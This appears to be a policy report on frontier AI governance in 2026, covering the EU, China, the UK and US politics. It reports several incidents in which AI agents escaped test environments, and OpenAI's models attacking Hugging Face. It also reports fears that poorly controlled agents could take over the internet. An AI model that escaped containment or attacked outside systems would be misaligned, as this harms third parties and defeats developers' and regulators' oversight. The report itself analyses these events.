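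A company that breaks the rules, ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's top fine of $10 million a day would reach that amount after 150 days.

A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act but not this date. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence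 pushback* (2026).

### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has requested information from AI companies. Its AI Office sent the first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

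On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

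The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but its spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine involving a frontier developer.

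The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had sounded tougher in September, when he told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But the unit that would evaluate the models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In November, a group of European nonprofits and researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The group wants the EU to be able to check developers' claims about training compute and test results, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

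Fear of American retaliation may also make the Commission cautious. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, the exemption covers a training run and most of the work that follows it.

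A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's wording partly supports this, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But an escape does not obviously put a model on the market, since nobody has offered it to customers.

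The exemption would protect a developer less if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe. The Commission could also argue that poor containment during research shows a failure to assess risk, an argument Bloomberg's sources suggest it is considering. If the companies challenge either argument, EU judges will have to decide how early in a model's development the Act applies.

### Gigafactories

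The EU is also trying to attract the projects it regulates. According to Xinhua, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers that would cost public and private investors about €30 billion in total. That is roughly a twentieth of what four American companies expect to spend on capital projects this year.

The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced chips. If they matched the H100 and ran at 40% utilization, one site could reach the AI Act's threshold in about three days:

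10^25 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

It could complete the example run in about five weeks. The Commission would then help pay for computers used to train models it may later have to restrict. Funding them could help enforcement, because a public funder can write reporting or safety conditions into its contracts before a run begins.

### Registration in China

China controls the release of AI services more closely than the EU does. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its model with at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It files the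 results with the regulator's provincial office, which passes them to the national office.

Officials can ask for changes or leave an application pending, so registration works much like a license. The tests mostly concern the content a model produces and were not designed to find out whether it could escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the rules do not cover training.

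The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argued that these rules gave the Chinese public little protection and mainly signaled the government's support for the industry. Her argument fits the early rules better than some of the recent ones. In a May 2026 policy on AI agents, three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

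China's policy on AI agents aims for them to reach 70% adoption in major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. In high-risk fields such as health care, companies will have to register agents with the government, and officials will be able to require recalls. In low-risk fields, companies will regulate themselves. Chinese leaders evidently see safety rules as a way to make wide adoption possible, and the policy does not limit how capable an agent may become.

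China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, confirmed in May that it was preparing one, according to Phoebe Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future*. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the work and write safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports. That could bring training under national rules for the first time. Companies would get transition periods and room to experiment but have to disclose safety risks and incidents, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The government has not published a draft.

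### Chips, power and sites in China

The planning agency that promises these safety rules also helps decide where China's data centers are built. In 2022 it and other agencies approved eight national computing hubs under the "East Data, West Computing" program, which steers data centers toward western provinces with cheap land and electricity. A company that wants to build a very large site elsewhere may have trouble getting power or approval.

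Chinese officials also influence which chips data centers use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces cut electricity bills for data centers that use domestic chips, which tend to need more power for the same work. These measures help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and give officials a way to slow a particular developer without passing an AI law.

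In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including model weights. The draft covers models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October 16 while officials consider the draft, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

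China's draft rule would not apply when foreign customers use a Chinese model through an app or website. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic restricted that kind of access. China would also exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for open-source models, so Moonshot AI and Alibaba could probably keep publishing many of theirs. The rule would therefore protect technology that companies keep private, but would do little to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

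### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

In 2023, Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models. The body, the AI Security Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. When the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models, the institute had to wait for the dispute to end.

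The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later they are still not law. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN in September 2026 that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies (*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), but he was speaking about international action.

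The argument for waiting to pass a law is that the institute depends on developers' goodwill. Developers share sensitive details with its staff partly because they cannot punish the companies, and a strict British law might lead American companies to launch elsewhere first. But that goodwill has already proved fragile, which is a reason to legislate. A statute could at least apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, whatever officials in Washington wanted.

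### Who could stop a training run or a release

The table compares legal powers over a company that does not want to cooperate. The speeds are estimates, because none of the three governments is known to have stopped a frontier training run.

| | Stopping a training run | Stopping a release | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No clear power before a model reaches the market | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Months, if it follows its usual steps |
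| China | No published procedure, but officials influence chips, power and sites | The Cyberspace Administration can withhold registration or suspend a service | Days |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations, for a run in Britain | Emergency regulations | Hours in theory, but only in a grave emergency |

The EU has the clearest written power over a release. The Commission does not need a court's permission, and the Act sets no minimum waiting period, so officials could act quickly if they already had strong evidence. Their record suggests a slower pace. The Commission received the latest answers from OpenAI and Anthropic 114 days after enforcement began, enough time for a developer to finish the 100-day example run.

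Chinese officials can probably act faster than those in the European Union or the United Kingdom. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi two days after announcing a security review of the company. Didi was not an AI developer, but the case shows how little warning a large Chinese firm may get. Officials could use the same informal authority to halt a training run, and the developer would have little chance of stopping them in court. The drawback of this speed is that outsiders cannot check whether officials acted because of safety, politics or industrial policy.

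British ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, but they lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A test result suggesting that a model might be dangerous would probably not be enough, since ministers would have to show that an emergency had occurred or was about to occur, and that ordinary laws were too slow or too weak.

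Where models are trained limits what all three governments can do. Most frontier models are trained in American data centers, so the European Union or the United Kingdom could block local users' access to a model but could not shut down the computers that train it.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said his government would watch the technology through the Justice Department, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

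The next day, at a Security Council meeting that France had convened, the heads of two leading American developers asked for international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways to measure AI capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Both said their companies would slow down if safety required it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

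The ban Amodei gives as an example may be easy to accept because it would change little by itself. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, no matter how a country makes them, but it has no inspection system. An AI agreement would face the same problem, so his proposal for shared tests and verification matters more than the ban.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, warned the council not to accept the companies' excuse that they are trapped in a race. "It is the product of choices," he said. His criticism is partly right, because Altman and Amodei can slow their own companies without a treaty, and both have since paused some work. But a treaty is still needed because neither can slow a competitor.

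White House adviser Michael Kratsios repeated Trump's refusal. He argued that governments should first build their own expertise and share what works, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules and cross-border cooperation. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution to regulate AI.

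### The agreement with China and other proposals

After their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If an American model attacked a Chinese power company during a test, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. The agreement does not limit the training or release of AI models. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American work while the country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

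Other governments have proposed permanent institutions. China's proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, though it had given few details when the newsletter AI Safety in China described the plan. Canada's is a Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them to act. Britain plans to put AI at the center of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

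The EU renewed its own push for a global pact after the Democrats won Congress in November, hoping that Trump's weaker position would make a deal more likely. Uuk reports that von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with Congress. But only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States, and two-thirds of the voting senators must then consent, so an agreement that binds American developers would need Trump or his successor to want one.

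## Who wants restriction and who wants permission

Americans who want to restrict AI often want to restrict different things. A family fighting a data center next door, a union worried about jobs and a researcher afraid of losing control of a model may support the same candidate but want different laws. Their opponents are also divided, especially over selling chips to China.

### Groups that want restriction

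Safety researchers want limits on the models themselves. They are a small group of voters, but they know the work firsthand. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). The Associated Press reports that others, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have kept their jobs and endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence.

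Progressives are also concerned about wealth and corporate power. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Progressives can add a ban to the Democratic agenda and question executives at hearings, but they need Republican votes to pass a ban over Trump's objections.

Some populist conservatives share this distrust of large technology companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is leading an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser, attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders. Bannon can reach Republican voters who would ignore Sanders, but neither he nor Hawley has persuaded Trump to support binding rules.

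Organized labor is on both sides. The Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws. The Teamsters have also campaigned for laws that require a human driver in self-driving trucks. But building-trades unions generally welcome data centers because their members build them.

Local opponents of data centers have achieved the most tangible results because they can stop a particular site through a council vote or a ballot measure. Few of them are trying to regulate training.

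Security officials mostly want early access to powerful models and control over who else gets them. They don't necessarily want slower development. The Pentagon, for example, fought Anthropic to get fewer limits on Claude. Legislators who oversee the intelligence agencies have gone further. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, has proposed a federal process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring.

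### Groups that want permission

The White House is the most important of those who favor permission because the president controls the agencies and can veto bills. On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax and argued that only China benefits from opposition to AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race with China, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*.

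Investors want a single national rule with light requirements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds a large stake in OpenAI and has invested billions of dollars in other AI companies, so it would lose money if regulation slowed their growth. Investors can also fund political campaigns.

Chipmakers sell more when developers build faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the risks of AI overblown, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Huang is also close to Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, he resigned on November 12 over the Megaspeed scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

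Construction firms and their suppliers have a similar interest in growth. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's September call to slow AI development, as investors worried about demand for chips and building materials.

People who put competition with China first agree with Nvidia about American data centers but often disagree about exports. They want the United States to lead China, and selling China better chips works against that goal. Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries have supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

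### The split within the administration

In May, David Sacks helped stop a draft order on model review. Lee (2026) points out in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that the draft contained no penalties, licensing or preclearance. Sacks had long been suspicious of safety rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

Other officials have been willing to restrict models, as they did with the June export-control order against Anthropic. Trump later cited his administration's actions against the company as proof that he could handle the danger himself.

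Trump objects mainly to rules that would bind him and the companies in advance. An export order or a private request is consistent with that objection because it leaves the decision to his officials. Many in Congress instead want a published standard that applies to every company and limits what officials can do.

### Why the parties do not divide cleanly

Several of the main bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have sponsors from both parties. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track AI agents and control what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

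In the Senate, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want victims of hacking by AI agents to be able to sue. The Republican leader, John Thune, has been revising a 2023 safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz. Drafts would reportedly make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms.

In mid-September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked Johnson and Jeffries to take up AI safety legislation immediately. They complained that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. The House instead left early for its election recess.

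On November 19, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Eight of its 29 founding members, including Moran, are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus cannot pass bills itself, but it plans to endorse them and to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief Congress after serious incidents.

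The members are a broad group who agree that Congress should act on safety but disagree widely on how much it should forbid. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Obernolte wants licensed assessors and emergency orders. In *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), Representative George Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether a false one.

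Party loyalty is a poor guide to who wants AI restricted, partly because politicians have other loyalties that bear on the issue. Republicans who defend states' rights may dislike federal preemption, and those with angry constituents may dislike data centers. Democrats may want stricter rules but also worry about American competitiveness, as Representative Jimmy Panetta of California does. Business is also divided. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

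### What the developers ask for

On June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It calls for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

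The plan also includes yearly outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and security for model weights. Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized evaluation.

Eight days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed giving the government more power. Officials would be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety standards. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan, identifies the power to block releases as the sharpest difference between the two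 companies.

By September both companies were calling for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that OpenAI supports national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of poorly controlled agents would do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was not proposing to halt training, and he set out three steps:

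- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his suggestion that competitors examine each other's models before release. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the plan the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for an industry-wide body that would test frontier models. The leaders agreed on slowing down, but each favored a somewhat different way of checking that companies did it.

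Trump replied by asking when leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and questioned whether their motives were "purely altruistic".

Companies can take Amodei's first step without government help, as Sacks suggests. The second step is harder, because competitors that agree to limit how fast they improve their products could violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

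### Whether the proposals serve the companies

OpenAI's June plan would help the company by removing overlapping state laws, leaving release decisions with OpenAI, and keeping rivals that had not been evaluated out of federal agencies. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the plan to both real safety concern and business interest, and suggests that mandatory review could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. But the plan would also subject OpenAI to audits and legal liability, so self-interest does not fully explain it.

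Amodei's June proposal would put more of his company's revenue at risk, since officials could block Anthropic's models along with everyone else's. Two days after he published it, the Commerce Department's order took two Anthropic models offline without the safeguards he had asked for against arbitrary decisions. He still kept calling for regulation. But he also wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

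Amodei's September plan drew sharper criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone favors whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

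Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning $80,000 would sit beside people paid five times as much for similar work, and would eventually apply to join them. If Anthropic's backers matched those salaries, the evaluator would depend on their money. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

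His objection to voluntary monitoring is persuasive, because a company can withdraw access that no law requires. He is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block models, and in September called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. But the problem of pay would remain under a mandatory system unless the government hired the evaluators or set their fees.

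The broader criticism is that regulation protects established companies because they can afford to comply. A $10 million audit, for example, would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Requiring both to pay for the audit would help the larger company, even if policymakers meant only to improve safety.

The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Lehane wants frontier rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. Training at the frontier also requires tens of thousands of chips, which cost far more than an audit. Exemptions work well for audits and incident reports, but less well for limits on the pace of improvement, which could stop a rich newcomer from catching up, and for rules that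 make it risky to publish model weights.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its publications. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because everything happening in safety made it an "ill-advised moment", though the company may have had other reasons to wait. Anthropic went public in November, then paused the release of new advanced models and delayed a training run. Its leaders evidently care about both money and safety, so legislators should judge each proposal by its terms.

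### What voters said

In NBC's exit poll of the November midterms, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), and two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it.

The 56% figure does not show which restriction voters want. Someone worried about electricity bills, someone worried about superintelligence, and a voter who liked AI and wanted more data centers could all give the same answer. The figure also does not show how AI ranks against other issues. Voters put the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher. Respondents to a Marquette poll in Wisconsin similarly ranked data centers below the cost of living, immigration and the economy,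 according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

CBS News interviewed thousands of voters at polling places and in the weeks before the election (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Most Republicans, like most voters overall, opposed a new data center in their area, but they mainly voted for Republican candidates. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data center, although one opinion does not necessarily cause the other.

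*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the researchers who ran an August survey of 1,000 adults, reports that 65% of respondents opposed data center construction in their community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The survey asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Environmental harm was the most common reason, at 28%. Another 15% mentioned quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% utility costs.

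The Republican majority is within the margin of error. If about 300 of the 1,000 people were Republicans, that margin would be nearly six points either way:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.057

The survey also found that opponents of data centers preferred Democratic House candidates to Republicans by 48% to 25%, and some link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That fits the claim that the issue helped Democrats but doesn't prove it, because the survey measured voting intentions only once and didn't track whether voters changed their minds.

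The Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. An AP-NORC poll found 53% "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. These findings give legislators good reason to support some regulation, but the poll questions did not offer a choice between audits, licensing and a ban.

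### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the midterms. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
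|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of differing state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Average spending per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

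Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Some of the committee's other donors are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of the political groups, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

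Much of the advertising did not mention AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes how Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of talking about whatever would help the candidate. An ad for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, for example, quoted Trump's praise of her. Voters who responded to such ads were not necessarily endorsing a position on AI.

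Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, including Senator Darline Graham in heavily Republican South Carolina, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation).

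The most direct contest was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite having more AI money on his side, though the result doesn't show how many votes either side's ads changed.

The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

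Winning candidates have not always done what their donors wanted, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then came out for state AI regulation. The group also backed Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act. His bill would preempt state laws, as the group wants, so supporting him was not necessarily a mistake.

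Donors who want to block legislation may still get good value for their money, since stopping a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. But Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money. The November results support his view for competitive districts, but members in safe seats may have more reason to worry about a well-funded primary opponent.

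### Which alliances hold

The table gives an estimate of how well each coalition would survive a detailed bill.

| Measure | Main supporters | Main opponents or doubters | Strength of the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Anthropic, OpenAI, members of both parties, many safety researchers | White House | Strong, but divided over state laws |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Anthropic, progressives, sponsors of emergency-order bills | White House opposes a statute; OpenAI's June plan left the power out | Moderate |
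| Tighter chip exports | Anthropic, OpenAI, rivals of China in both parties | Nvidia | Strong |
| Limits on data centers | Local residents, many Democrats, some Republicans | White House, developers, building trades | Strong locally, weak nationally |
| Preemption of state AI laws | White House, investors, OpenAI if federal rules replace them | Many state officials, progressives, some Republicans | Weak without federal rules |
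| Pause and ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar, Khanna, some safety researchers | White House, most supporters of light regulation | Narrow |

Audits attract the widest support because companies can expect predictable rules from them, legislators can expect information, and safety researchers can expect outside access to models. Federal preemption of state law could still divide these groups, since companies want one national standard and Trahan now wants states to be able to set stricter rules.

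Members of the chip alliance only have to agree that China should have less AI, not that AI is dangerous. Some would therefore support export controls and oppose any limit on American training.

Opponents of data centers and supporters of AI safety are weaker allies than the election results suggest. Amodei wants binding rules for models but says hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for broader economic worries. Anthropic has promised to cover electricity rate increases rather than build less. Residents who win lower bills or a quieter site may have no further reason to fight over AI training.

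A ban has the smallest coalition because it would require most supporters of audits to give up something they want. Whitesides, Moran and Amodei all expect regulated companies to keep building more capable AI. Even if Bannon and Sanders attend the same conference, they may not agree on a new federal department, the taxes to fund it, or the power to imprison executives.

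## The order in which governments act and what may come next

Since 2023, American officials have mostly responded to frontier AI in the same broad order. They accepted voluntary promises from companies until a new capability alarmed them. The executive branch then acted quickly under its existing powers. Bills came later, and Congress has yet to pass a law on the safety of frontier models.

| Date | What happened | Type of step |
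|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make safety promises to the Biden White House | Voluntary promises |
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report large training runs | Executive action under a 1950 law |
| 2023 to May 2024 | Senators hold nine private forums and publish a report | Study by Congress |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities | Alarming capability |
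| June 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary review before release; the Commerce Department's export-control order takes two models offline | Executive action, partly under a 2018 law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Bills |
| September 2026 | Six company leaders sign an accord with Trump | Voluntary promises |

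These measures have not followed a strict order. Biden issued his order without waiting for an accident, and companies were still making voluntary promises in September 2026, after House members had introduced detailed bills. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the September accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the outside auditors. But Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord also says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Voluntary promises like these can delay legislation or provide a basis for it.

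The sharpest change came in April 2026. For months before that, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump's officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. By mid-June, after the Mythos announcement, the administration had set up a review of new models and forced two off the market.

The executive usually moves first because fewer people have to agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order took about a day of talks and one letter. Before Congress passed its permitting law, one House committee held 18 hearings on permitting, with 81 witnesses, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*. Executive action is also easier to undo. Biden's reporting requirement, for example, lasted less than 15 months.

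Congress's first attempt at AI legislation produced little. Senate leader Chuck Schumer's closed-door forums led to a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, but bills on deceptive election content and high-risk AI systems failed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, because it kept the press and the public from learning why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings might have helped, but the bills would still have needed Republican votes.

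### Sudden events and policy change

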